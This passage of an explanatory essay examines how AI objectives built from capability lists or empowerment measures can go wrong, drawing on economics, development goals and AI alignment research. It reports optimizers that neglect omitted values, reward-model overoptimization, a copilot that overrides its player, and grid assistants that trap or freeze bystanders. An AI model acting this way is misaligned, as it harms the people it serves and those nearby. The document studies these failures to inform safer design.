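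Sen replied in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004) that people assess capabilities for many purposes, from measuring poverty to defending human rights, and that they should select and weigh capabilities for each purpose through public discussion. He rejects a "fixed and final" list that would serve every purpose. Since Nussbaum also allows revision, they disagree mainly about who should choose the capabilities. Robeyns reads Sen as willing to select capabilities for a particular policy, provided that the people it affects have a say.

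Nussbaum's list also has a narrower purpose than an optimizer would need. Her theory of justice sets out what a government owes its citizens, and she says in her later book *Creating Capabilities* that it does not comprehensively assess the quality of life. A system that treated the ten capabilities as everything worth having would be misusing her theory.

In 2003, Robeyns proposed that researchers state their list openly, justify how they arrived at it and fit it to the context. They would first list everything that matters, then make a shorter list of what the data allow. Her own list for studying gender inequality in Western societies has 14 items, including care work and control over one's time. Course notes for Pomona College's *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160* object that she and Nussbaum do much the same thing, since both propose lists to educated audiences and amend them after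 feedback. This is a fair point about who takes part, but comparing the full list with the shorter one still shows what an optimizer using the shorter one would ignore. Robeyns also advises researchers to name the dimensions they could not measure and make an informed guess at how including them would have changed the results.

Engineers can choose what to measure without noticing. Lundgard (2020), in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, points out that anyone who describes unfairness as a problem of "resource allocation" has already decided to measure resources. He suggests choosing capabilities through a participatory, democratic process, though even a fair vote could leave out something only a few people need. Designers of AI objectives that count reachable goals must also decide which goals to include.

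### Paying for one task out of two

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of what happens when an employer can measure only some of an employee's tasks. One of their examples was a teacher who should both improve test scores and encourage curiosity. In a simple version, she spends *t*₁ hours on test material and *t*₂ on curiosity. The school pays a salary *w* and a bonus *b* for each hour's worth of test results, and her effort has a cost *c* that depends only on the total hours:

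teacher's gain = *w* + *bt*₁ − *c*(*t*₁ + *t*₂)

If a teacher moves an hour from encouraging curiosity to teaching test material, she gains *b* in bonus pay and works no harder. Any bonus, however small, therefore gives her a reason to stop encouraging curiosity altogether. She has a financial reason to do both only if both pay the same. Since the school cannot measure curiosity, it cannot pay for it, and may do better to offer a flat salary with no bonus and rely on the work she is willing to do anyway.

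The result changes if the tasks do not compete. A bonus for test results need not harm curiosity, and may help it, if the teacher has spare time or if children who read well also become more curious.

American schools faced a similar incentive after the No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 began penalizing them for low scores in reading and mathematics. In a 2007 survey by the Center on Education Policy, a research group, 62% of school districts said they had increased the time elementary schools spent on these subjects. To make room, 44% said they had cut time from other subjects or activities, such as science, art or recess. The survey is good evidence that schools diverted time, but it doesn't show how much less children learned in the subjects that were cut back.

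In a randomized experiment in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, bonuses for teachers based on mathematics and language scores also improved pupils' results in science and social studies, which earned no bonus. Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman reported in 2011 that the bonuses had raised scores by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language after two years. Better reading and arithmetic may have helped pupils in the other subjects, or their teachers may have had effort to spare.

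*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) compares the designer of an AI system to the employer in such models. But an optimizer has no equivalent of the flat salary. A teacher on a flat salary may still care about her pupils, whereas a program whose objective gives every outcome the same value has no basis for choosing between them.

### What an optimizer does with an omitted capability

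Suppose an agency has 10 units of money to divide between schooling, *x*, and protection from violence at home, *y*. The true value of a division is √*x* + √*y*, so each extra unit does more good where less has been spent. The agency gives the decision to an optimizer whose objective includes only schooling.

| Schooling | Protection | Optimizer's score, √*x* | True value, √*x* + √*y* |
|---|---|---|---|
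| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.73 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.65 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

If the agency starts with too little schooling, the optimizer's score and the true value rise together until the split is even, so an observer who checked only the early results would trust the optimizer. After that, the score keeps rising while the true value falls at an increasing rate. Moving the first unit from protection to schooling lowers the true value by 0.02, and moving the last lowers it by 0.84. The optimizer finishes with no protection and a true value of 3.16, compared with 4.47 for an even split.

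*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this pattern. In its model, a person cares about a set of attributes of the world, but the AI system's objective includes only some of them. Each attribute has a minimum value, and increasing it uses up a limited resource. The first theorem is that if the optimizer settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were higher, the optimizer could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise its score, so the state would not be final.

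How much harm this does depends on the formula for the true value. If the true value in the example were *x* + *y*, it would be 10 however the agency divided the money. With square roots, the optimizer lowers the value, but never below 3.16. If the value were ln *x* + ln *y*, it would fall without limit as protection approached zero.

The second theorem explains the difference. It requires that, for any given level of value, however low, the states that are both possible and worth at least that much form a bounded set (strictly, a compact one). Pushing the world far enough in any direction then makes it either impossible or worse than that level. The logarithms meet this condition when the attributes are measured as ln *x* and ln *y*. The simple sum does not, because without minimums a gain in one attribute could make up for any loss in the other. When the condition holds, optimizing any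 incomplete objective with any algorithm eventually pushes the true value below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that the guarantee fails without the condition.

They illustrated the result with a simulated system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, but include only two of these in the objective. Whichever two they included, the system eventually left the designers worse off than at the start.

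The assumption most likely to fail for capabilities is that every attribute uses up resources. Children who are safe at home probably learn better, so cutting their protection could lower the schooling score. An optimizer would then keep only as much protection for pupils as its effect on their scores justified, and none for people outside school, such as their grandparents. Such links between capabilities may also explain why the Indian bonuses did no damage outside the rewarded subjects.

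Later work has also studied objectives that are inaccurate rather than incomplete. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* cites a 2022 study by Leo Gao and colleagues, who used one AI model's ratings as a stand-in for human judgement and trained other models to imitate them. When they optimized a language model to score well with these imitators, the original model's ratings rose and then fell, much like the values in the last column of the table.

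*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that adding an item to an objective can also do harm. In its main example, an agent can reach a very valuable goal through an intermediate state. If the objective even slightly rewards being in that state, the highest-scoring policy can be to stay there indefinitely. An employment agency credited for each week people spend in training could likewise keep them on courses and never find them jobs.

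### Neglect under the Millennium Development Goals

In 2001, the United Nations drew up the Millennium Development Goals from a broader declaration that world leaders had adopted the year before. The list eventually had eight goals, 21 targets and 60 indicators, most with a deadline of 2015. *The Power of Numbers* (Fukuda-Parr, Yamin and Greenstein, 2013 working paper; 2014 article) summarizes 11 case studies of the goals' effects. The UN introduced the goals to make reporting consistent, but by 2005 it was urging countries to plan their policies around them.

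The case studies describe many aims that were narrowed or dropped. Governments had agreed in 1990 to improve adult literacy, secondary schooling and the quality of education, but the new target covered only completing primary school. The goal for gender equality included only one of 13 points from a 1995 conference in Beijing. The UN dropped aims from the original declaration, such as combating violence against women and protecting the freedom of the media, because it wanted targets with agreed indicators and robust data.

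Fukuda-Parr and colleagues also report how rich countries divided their aid. The table gives yearly averages, with amounts in billions of dollars at 2011 prices.

| Purpose | Share of aid, 1995–2000 | Share of aid, 2007–2011 | Amount, 1995–2000 | Amount, 2007–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases | 1% | 7% | $0.4 | $5.7 |
| Education | 10% | 12% | $3.6 | $9.6 |
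| Water and sanitation | 10% | 7% | $3.6 | $5.9 |
| Agriculture | 7% | 5% | $2.8 | $4.6 |
| Economic infrastructure | 32% | 22% | $11.8 | $18.2 |

The smaller shares of aid going to agriculture and infrastructure suggest that donors moved away from them. Outright neglect seems unlikely, though, because total aid grew so much that spending on agriculture rose by two thirds. Some of that growth came late. Between 1995–2000 and 2001–2006, average yearly aid fell slightly for infrastructure and from $161 million to $101 million for food crops. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues attribute the later attention to food to the crisis of 2008, not to the goals.

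The figures also don't show that the list caused the changes. Hunger and water both had targets, yet agriculture and water lost share. HIV gained the most, but its campaigners were winning support before the goals existed, and they got HIV included. Since we can't compare these changes with a world that had no such goals, the safest reading is that donors changed their priorities within a growing budget. Under a fixed budget, like the agency's 10 units, the same change in shares would have reduced spending on the areas that lost share.

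### Capabilities without data

A capability can be missing from a list because nobody has measured it, and then remain unmeasured because it is not on the list. Two contributors to the case studies, Malcolm Langford and Inga Winkler, argue that gaps in data are common where governments have neglected a problem. Excluding a subject for lack of data therefore compounds the neglect. They would rather use new goals as a reason to collect the data.

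OPHI, the centre behind the global poverty index, began work in 2007 on dimensions that poverty surveys usually omit. It proposed short sets of questions on the quality of work, agency, physical safety, the ability to go about without shame, and psychological wellbeing.

Domestic violence is hard to ask about because the person responsible may be in the next room. For the domestic violence module of the Demographic and Health Surveys, interviewers question only one woman per household, and only in private. The most closely controlled women may therefore be the least likely to answer. Reports can also increase when women gain somewhere safe to go, so minimizing reported violence could favor closing shelters.

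Shame can determine whether people use the help they are offered. Robeyns cites Tom de Herdt's study of food relief in Kinshasa, which treats freedom from public shame as a precondition of agency. A relief programme scored on meals served could make people queue in full view of their neighbours without lowering its score.

Agency is even harder to standardize. Sen defines an agent as someone who brings about change and whose achievements can be judged by her own values and objectives. Researchers can ask a woman whether she decides what the household buys, but her answer tells them little about her agency if she would rather decide where the family lives.

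### Longer lists, dashboards and floors

Lengthening the list helps when the new item competes with the old ones for money or time, as protection does with schooling. But listed items can still be neglected. The target for income poverty overshadowed those for employment and hunger, though all three were under the first Millennium goal. The theorem also applies to any list, however long, that leaves something out.

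A dashboard shows several indicators side by side without combining them. In 2024, the UN's members called for an independent expert group to recommend a limited number of indicators to complement gross domestic product, and in 2025 the Secretary-General appointed one, co-chaired by the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig. A dashboard lets officials see that safety is falling while incomes rise. But an optimizer would still need a rule for trading off the indicators, which would turn the dashboard into an index. A dashboard is more useful as an alarm, with indicators that the optimizer is not rewarded for improving but that people check before letting it continue.

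Minimums require less agreement about weights. If the agency requires at least 4 units of protection, the optimizer chooses 6 units of schooling and 4 of protection, for a true value of 4.45, almost as high as the best possible. But the optimizer will cut protection to the minimum, so a minimum of 1 would give a true value of only 4.00. Enforcing the minimum also requires measuring protection. Where numbers are unavailable, a legal requirement can replace a numerical minimum, and Yamin and a co-author suggest deadlines for putting specific legal protections into effect.

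Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a stricter rule, under which the optimizer must leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any rise in the score is then a real gain, as long as the objective values the listed attributes correctly. But the rule can also block improvements. If the agency starts with 1 unit of schooling and 9 of protection, the optimizer can do nothing, even though moving money to schooling would help. The rule is also difficult to apply to attributes that nobody has thought to mention.

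### Revising the list as harm appears

The other remedy is to keep changing the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value of a little more of it, relative to the resources it uses. With 1 unit of schooling and 9 of protection, another unit of money is worth three times as much in schooling, so the agency should tell the optimizer to raise schooling. At an even split the sensitivities are equal, and the agency should stop the optimizer. They prove that repeated small steps like this improve the outcome if the optimizer wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the optimizer might destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once.

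Revision can stall when there are more than two capabilities. Suppose health and safety each get 1 unit of money and schooling gets 8. If the objective can include only health, the optimizer might fund health by taking money from safety, which would make things worse. A combined rule avoids this by listing the most and least sensitive attributes, here health and schooling, and holding safety constant. Repeating this with new pairs eventually leads to the best division.

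These results assume that the person revising the objective knows at each step how much every attribute matters. Real institutions learn more slowly, and some harm is irreversible. For example, restoring the budget for protection would not undo deaths that occurred while it was zero.

Revision also depends on who can make themselves heard. After the UN had drawn up the Millennium goals, HIV campaigners got a target for access to treatment added. A woman whose husband controls her phone has no comparable lobby, and if surveys do not ask about violence, the harm will not appear in the statistics either. An agency that intends to correct its list therefore needs ways for people to report losses that its indicators do not cover.

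## What does an AI assistant do when it maximizes a person's influence?

Some AI researchers measure how much a person's actions can change what happens next, instead of listing the person's capabilities, and train an assistant to increase that influence. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced this measure, called empowerment, in 2005 to guide artificial agents that had no set task. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) explains the idea with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open. Economists make a similar case for flexibility, but unlike empowerment, their formula requires the probability of each preference a person might later have.

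### One door or four

Empowerment comes from information theory, where the capacity of a channel is the most information it can carry. Here the channel runs from a person's actions, *A*, to the state of the world afterwards, *S*:

Empowerment = the maximum of H(*S*) − H(*S* | *A*)

H(*S*) is the uncertainty, in bits, about which state will follow. H(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know what the person did. The difference is how much we learn about the outcome from knowing her action. Empowerment is the maximum of this difference over all the probability distributions she could use to choose her actions, so it measures the influence she could have, whether or not she uses it.

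Suppose Ana is in a room with one door, and can stay or leave. Each action has only one possible result, so H(*S* | *A*) is zero. H(*S*) is largest when she is equally likely to stay or leave, so her empowerment is 1 bit. If the room has four doors leading to different places, she can reach five states, and her empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. Whenever each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct states the person can reach.

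| Ana's situation | Empowerment |
|---|---|
| One door | 1 bit |
| One door that jams half the time | 0.32 bits |
| Four doors to four different places | 2.32 bits |
| Four doors, but one is too small for her and two lead to the same place | 1.58 bits |
| A guard moves her to one of five places at random, whatever she does | 0 bits |

The fourth row adapts an example from *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020). Unlike a simple count of options, empowerment doesn't rise when an assistant offers one destination under two names. It also depends on reliability. A door that jams half the time adds less than half as much empowerment as one that always opens. In the last row, Ana may end up anywhere, but her actions don't affect where.

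### Potential and actual influence

Effective empowerment replaces the maximum with the person's actual behaviour. If Ana always takes the same door to visit her sister, her action is completely predictable, so her effective empowerment is zero even though her empowerment is still 2.3 bits.

Neither formula contains a goal, so an assistant can use either without guessing what the person wants. This avoids mistakes like the one in Du and colleagues' example, where a robot wrongly infers that a person wants to go through door B and opens it instead of door C. Ignoring goals also gives some protection against adaptive preferences, because an assistant cannot raise Ana's empowerment by teaching her to want less.

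Effective empowerment gives less protection. A woman who has stopped trying doors she believes are closed to her shows no influence over where they lead. Useful advice can even lower the score. If Ana doesn't know which door leads to her sister, she may try them at random. Once an assistant tells her, she always takes the right one, and her effective empowerment at that choice falls to zero.

Researchers use effective empowerment because it is easier to estimate than the maximum. To calculate the maximum, they must know what would follow from actions the person never takes, which is again the problem of untaken options. Salge and colleagues explain that observing behaviour is not enough and that someone has to intervene and see what changes. Effective empowerment needs only a record of what people did and what followed, so it measures the influence they exercise, much as a functioning records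 what they achieve.

### Helping without knowing the goal

In 2017 Christoph Salge and Polani proposed three rules based on empowerment as a substitute for Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. One was to keep the human's empowerment high, as *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) recounts. Du and colleagues then tested the idea with real users, which they believe nobody had done successfully before. They trained assistants on a combined reward:

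assistant's reward = general reward + *c* × human's empowerment

The general reward covers matters such as avoiding collisions, and *c* sets how much empowerment counts.

In the simulation, heavy blocks trap a person on a grid. An assistant can move the blocks but isn't told where the person wants to go. The table shows the results when four blocks surrounded a person in the centre.

| Assistant's method | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
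|---|---|---|
| Infer the goal from two candidates, including the true one | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infer the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infer the goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximize empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the square the person wanted. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further evidence about the goal. Maximizing empowerment was slower but avoided this failure.

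Next, 20 people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing site. A software copilot shared the controls but wasn't given the site's location. Calculating empowerment in real time was too slow, so Du and colleagues simulated ten random continuations from each position and used the variance of the final positions as a rough proxy. Variance and empowerment can rank situations differently. On a line, an even chance of ending at 0 or 10 has a variance of 25, while five equally likely places from 3 to 7 have a variance of 2, even though five possible outcomes mean more empowerment than two.

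Even so, people landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% of the time with one trained without the empowerment term. The empowerment copilot slowed and steadied the craft. Players said this gave them somewhat less control over the side thrusters, and they did not rate their own control significantly higher once the researchers corrected for the number of survey questions.

When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered instead of landing, because landing would have reduced the number of places the craft could still reach. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a family that has fewer choices of holiday destination after having a child, though nobody wants an assistant that hinders families from having children. Many valuable goals involve commitments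 that reduce a person's options.

Myers and colleagues used effective empowerment to make the approach work in more complicated settings. Their system learns to predict later states both with and without knowing the person's current action. The difference between the predictions estimates the action's influence, and the assistant learns to increase that influence now and in the future. On grids with five or more blocks, the older method did worse than an assistant that moved randomly, while the new one did much better.

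They also tested it in the cooking game Overcooked, with a simulated cook trained to imitate a player. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 points, compared with 69 when the assistant moved randomly and 5 with the older method. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the advantage was small: 8.4 points, compared with 6.0 and 5.7. No people took part in these tests.

A theorem in the same paper connects influence to what people want:

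√(effective empowerment) ≤ (*β*/e) × average reward

Here *β* describes how consistently the person picks better actions, and e is about 2.718. Raising effective empowerment therefore raises a lower bound on the person's average reward, if the assistant looks far enough ahead. The proof also assumes that people can eventually reach every state and that their possible goals are spread evenly over all states. Counting the options on a menu relies on a similar assumption, that every order of preference is equally likely. Because the guarantee is averaged over all goals, it is little help to a player whose goal is to land.

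### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied effective empowerment to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. Such assistants often suggest a long block that begins well but contains a wrong assumption, which the programmer then has to fix. The new method, called Empower, trains them to write the predictable parts and stop when the programmer has a decision to make:

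1. Take an existing program and cut it at a random point.
2. Use a language model to calculate the probability of each following token (a short piece of text), and multiply the probabilities together.
3. Keep the longest continuation whose total probability is above a threshold, 2^(−*η*).
4. Train the assistant to write that continuation and then stop.

Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.5. Their running products are 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.45. In the simulated tests, *η* was 0.32, which makes the threshold about 0.80. The assistant would therefore learn to write the first three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

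Ellis and colleagues trained the assistants on a language model's attempts to solve 4,138 programming problems. Language models also played the programmer in the tests. The table gives the share of 554 competition problems that each pair of programmer and assistant solved. The middle column is for assistants trained to write the next 20 tokens wherever they are in a solution, and the last is for the best alternative tested.

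| Simulated programmer and assistant | Empower | Next 20 tokens | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B with Llama 8B | 28.2% | 9.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama 70B with Qwen 8B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 19.8% |
| Llama 70B with Qwen 14B | 24.9% | 14.5% | 17.4% |
| Gemma 27B with Llama 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 27B with Qwen 8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 27B with Qwen 14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 10.1% |

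Empower came first in every row, though its lead in the second is within the margin of error. The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 192% over a trained baseline, is close to the gain in the top row. The other rows show gains of 31% to 151% over the same baseline.

Eighteen people then worked on a Python problem, first alone and then with two assistants in random order, without knowing which was which. One used Empower with *η* set to 4, a much looser threshold of about 6%. The other was the same model without the training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. 78% said they would enjoy using Empower more, a statistically significant result. Empower made 38% fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and people accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2% of the other assistant's. That works out to about 17 accepted suggestions per person for Empower and 21 for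 the other assistant.

People may have preferred Empower simply because it interrupted them less and its suggestions were about half as long, at 44 characters compared with 82. A better test would have compared it with an assistant that made equally few and equally short suggestions but chose them without regard to predictability. The simulations partly address this, since Empower also beat assistants limited to ten tokens. But all these comparisons are between assistants, so they do not establish how much any assistant increased what a programmer could do alone.

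### Options or predictability?

Empower measures predictability. Ellis and colleagues justify this by proving that the effective empowerment of writing a token cannot exceed the uncertainty about which token comes next. If a language model can predict the token, the programmer's choice of it carries little information about the future, so she loses little influence by letting the assistant write it.

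The reverse does not follow, because a variable's name may be hard to predict and reappear throughout the program without affecting what the program does. Predictable behaviour also does not mean that a person has few options, since someone who fasts every Friday is easy to predict even when they have plenty of food.

What counts as a decision also depends on the model making the predictions. Ellis and colleagues didn't give that model the problem description. If they had, more of the code would probably have been predictable, and the assistant would have learned to write more before stopping, even though the programmer's options would have been the same. If the model predicted her perfectly, the assistant would leave her nothing to write. This is how flexibility loses its value when an optimizer can foresee what people will choose. She can still reject a code suggestion, but an assistant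 that booked her appointments or replied to her employer might act before she could object.

### The person in the way

An assistant that increases one person's influence may reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this on grids of 25 squares containing a user, a bystander, an assistant and movable boxes. They trained the assistant to help only the user, then compared the bystander's effective empowerment with its level when the assistant acted at random. Each row of the table gives the share of 100 layouts in which the bystander lost influence.

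| What the assistant could do | Assistant maximizes the user's empowerment | Assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The figures range from 27% to 96% overall, but only from 27% to 56% for assistants that maximized empowerment. The 96% came from an assistant that inferred the user's goal. The difference between the two objectives was statistically significant only in the last two rows, where the assistant had the most power. Yang and colleagues suggest that a goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because the bystander's movements interfered with the user's goal. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander would move randomly, so freezing gained the assistant less.

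The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. One that could push boxes but not pull them stayed on the square the bystander was trying to reach. Another narrowed a passage and stood in it. A third left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them didn't help the user. This last case counts as a loss because the baseline is an assistant that moves boxes at random, which would sometimes have let the bystander out. If the baseline were no assistant at all, leaving the bystander trapped would count as no change.

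Yang and colleagues also tried maximizing the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, on a separate set of 110 layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. Adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective raised it in 52% of these layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Across the 106, the user reached fewer goals and the bystander reached more.

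The equal weights are a moral choice, like those used to divide money between Ana and Boris. An assistant maximizing the sum would take one bit from the bystander to give the user slightly more than one. Adding up influence can also count the same freedom twice. Suppose two people share a room whose only door will let one of them out and then lock. Each has 1 bit of empowerment if the other stays put, for a total of 2 bits. But together they can bring about only three outcomes, or 1.58 bits, because they cannot both leave. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) likewise warns that the formula for one agent does not extend directly to several who interact.

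### From a grid to a life

The grid results show that an assistant can harm a bystander without being told to, and that its objective affects how often this happens. The percentages are not estimates of how often assistants would harm bystanders in homes or offices, because Yang and colleagues generated layouts in which boxes hemmed in the user at the start, to give the assistant something to help with. They also looked only three moves ahead when measuring influence, and assumed that everyone moved randomly.

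The computation needed grows quickly as an agent looks further ahead. In a maze that Salge and colleagues describe, an agent has five possible actions at each step, so there are 125 sequences of three actions but about 95 trillion sequences of twenty. Approximations can reduce the computation, but a short horizon distorts the measure when it is applied to a human life. An assistant that looked only a month ahead would count a three-year degree as a month of lost free time.

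Code completion is closer to ordinary use because real people wrote the programs, but it is still an unusually easy case. The computer records every keystroke, and the programmer can delete a bad suggestion. Ellis and colleagues also tested only short, self-contained problems, which they acknowledge differ from everyday software in style and difficulty. When Ana looks for work, nobody has a complete record of what she does or knows what would have happened if she had sent the applications she didn't send.

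Someone also has to decide which differences between states count. If the assistant describes Ana's life only by her location, it will miss whether she is allowed to take a job when she gets there. If it records every detail, a choice among eight pairs of socks counts as 3 bits and a choice between two careers as only 1, because the formula includes influence over things no one cares about. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) objects that the measure has no clear interpretation as an ability to attain goals. To exclude trivial choices, a designer has to decide which outcomes matter, and so needs something like the list of capabilities that empowerment was supposed to replace.

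## Can an AI objective count the goals a person could reach?

One way to exclude trivial choices is to measure what people could attain instead of what they could affect. Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and the independent researcher Ram Potham propose this in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, published in August 2026. They cite Sen and draw on the capability approach for inspiration. Their AI system has a list of possible human goals, called the goal family. It estimates how likely a person would be to attain each goal if she pursued it, without trying to work out what anyone wants.

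### From one goal to individual power

A goal is a set of states of the world in which the person has what she wants. Her capability for that goal, *C*, is 1 if she has already attained it. Otherwise,

*C* = *γ* × (the average *C* she can expect one step later)

Here *γ* is slightly below 1, so *C* is the probability that she attains the goal, discounted for delay. Suppose each step is a month and *γ* is 0.99. If a year's training would certainly get Ana a nursing job, her capability for that goal is 0.99¹² = 0.89. If only half of trainees find a job, it is 0.44. A three-year degree that is sure to succeed scores 0.70, so long commitments still count, but for less.

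Heitzig and Potham derive most of their capability measure from axioms. Capability must depend only on how likely each course of events is, can be zero only if the goal is out of reach, and must rise when prospects at the next step improve. Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest of the several formulas that satisfy these axioms.

Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals in the family:

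*I* = log₂(*C*₁^*ζ* + *C*₂^*ζ* + …)

Each part of the formula follows from a further assumption:

- **A sum:** Only the capabilities matter, not which goals they belong to. A goal that is equally attainable in two situations does not affect how they rank, and an unreachable goal adds nothing.
- **An exponent *ζ* above 1:** Power rises if a goal that is already easier to attain becomes more attainable and a harder one becomes less attainable by the same amount. This favours reliability. Delaying every goal equally must not change any ranking, which leaves powers as the only possible form.
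- **A logarithm:** If two parts of a person's life do not affect each other, her total power is the sum of her power in each.

Heitzig and Potham recommend an exponent of 2. The table uses it and ignores delays.

| Ana's situation | Sum of squared probabilities | Individual power |
|---|---|---|
| Two goals, either of which she can attain for sure | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 bit |
| A choice between two coin tosses, with a different goal on each side of each coin | 4 × ¼ = 1 | 0 bits |
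| Four goals, any of which she can attain for sure | 4 | 2 bits |
| Four goals, one of which chance picks whatever she does | 4 × 1/16 = ¼ | −2 bits |

With an exponent of 1, the two coin tosses would also be worth 1 bit, as much as the two sure goals. The last two rows give the reason for choosing 2. Heitzig and Potham think that a person at the mercy of chance should be as far below zero as a person in full control is above it. This is an argument from symmetry, and someone who cared more or less about reliability could reasonably choose another number. (The full version also requires every state to belong to some goal. A person has then always attained at least one, which stops her power from being negative. The examples here leave that goal out.)

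Individual power and empowerment sometimes give the same value. Both are 0.32 bits for a door that jams half the time. But when the guard moves Ana to one of five places at random, her empowerment is 0 and her individual power is −2.3 bits.

### From one person to a population

To serve many people, the robot combines their individual power into a single figure:

*P* = −log₂(2^(−*ξI*₁) + 2^(−*ξI*₂) + …)

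The axioms here treat everyone alike and require *P* to rise when power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one. They also require that adding an all-powerful person to the population change nothing, which keeps the robot focused on people with little power. The setting *ξ* determines how strong that focus is.

With *ξ* = 1, taking one of Ana's 100 options would be justified if it gave two more to someone who also has 100, or five more to someone who has 200. Her last real choice is better protected, because if she and Boris each have 1 bit, no gain to Boris can justify reducing her to 0 bits.

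This protection weakens as the population grows. Suppose Chandra also has 1 bit. If the robot took Ana's last choice while raising Boris and Chandra from two sure goals to eight each, the sum in brackets would fall from 1.5 to 1.25 and *P* would rise, so the robot would do it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proves that the protection holds against gains to as many as 2^*ξ* − 1 other people who start with 1 bit. Protecting one person against gains to eight billion others would require a *ξ* of about 33. Heitzig and Potham concede that their aversion to inequality may already look extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

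The formula partly avoids counting the same freedom twice, because it averages over what other people might be trying to do. In the shared room, for example, the door lets one person out and then locks. If Boris is as likely to try to leave as to stay, and a coin toss decides who gets out when both try, Ana can get out with probability 0.75. Her individual power is then log₂(1 + 0.75²), or 0.64 bits, instead of the 1 bit she would have alone.

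The robot then combines people's power over time into a single score. At each step it calculates 2^(−*ηP*), which is large when people have little power. It sums these figures with less weight on later steps, averages over the possible futures, and takes the negative logarithm, so that more power gives a higher score. The axioms for this stage would allow a robot that favored gambles or power that is uneven over time, but Heitzig and Potham choose settings that penalize both. With *η* = 1 and no discounting, giving Ana 1 bit in each of two years scores higher than giving her 2 bits in one year and none in the other, so the robot has a reason to make her options last.

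### Why the robot does not always take the best action

The robot chooses its action at random, with probabilities proportional to 2^(*βQ*), where *Q* is an action's expected long-term power. Heitzig and Potham call this soft maximization. With *β* = 5, an action that scores 1 bit higher than another is 32 times as likely to be chosen.

They give two reasons for not fully maximizing the measure. The robot's model of the world may be wrong, and the measure will almost certainly miss some subtle aspect of power, which a full maximizer could drive to a terrible level. They cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work on incomplete objectives for this second danger. A lower *β* reduces the risk from actions that only seem empowering, but makes the robot more likely to take actions that are disempowering even by its own measure.

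Soft maximization protects people only against small errors. With *β* = 5, a robot that overrates a harmful action enough to put it 3 bits ahead of the best alternative is 2¹⁵ (about 33,000) times as likely to take the harmful action as the alternative. When there are many actions, the randomness can also keep the robot from choosing the best one. If the best action competes with 1,000 others that are each 1 bit worse, the robot picks it only 3% of the time.

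### What such a robot would do

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) tested an earlier version of the objective in a small simulated grid. A locked door cut a simulated person off from the square she wanted to reach. The robot did not know which square this was, and the goal family contained every open square. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This is encouraging because nobody rewarded these steps separately. But opening the only door increases a person's options on almost any measure, so the result provides little evidence on whether individual power is a better target than empowerment.

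The other predictions come from mathematical analysis of very simple situations. In one, the robot decides how many options to offer a person who sometimes picks the wrong one. Her chance of picking the one she wants from *k* options is e^*b*/(e^*b* + *k* − 1), where *b* describes how reliably she chooses. The table shows the results for *b* = 3.

| Options on the menu | Chance of picking the one she wants | Individual power |
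|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.8 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.4 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.5 bits |

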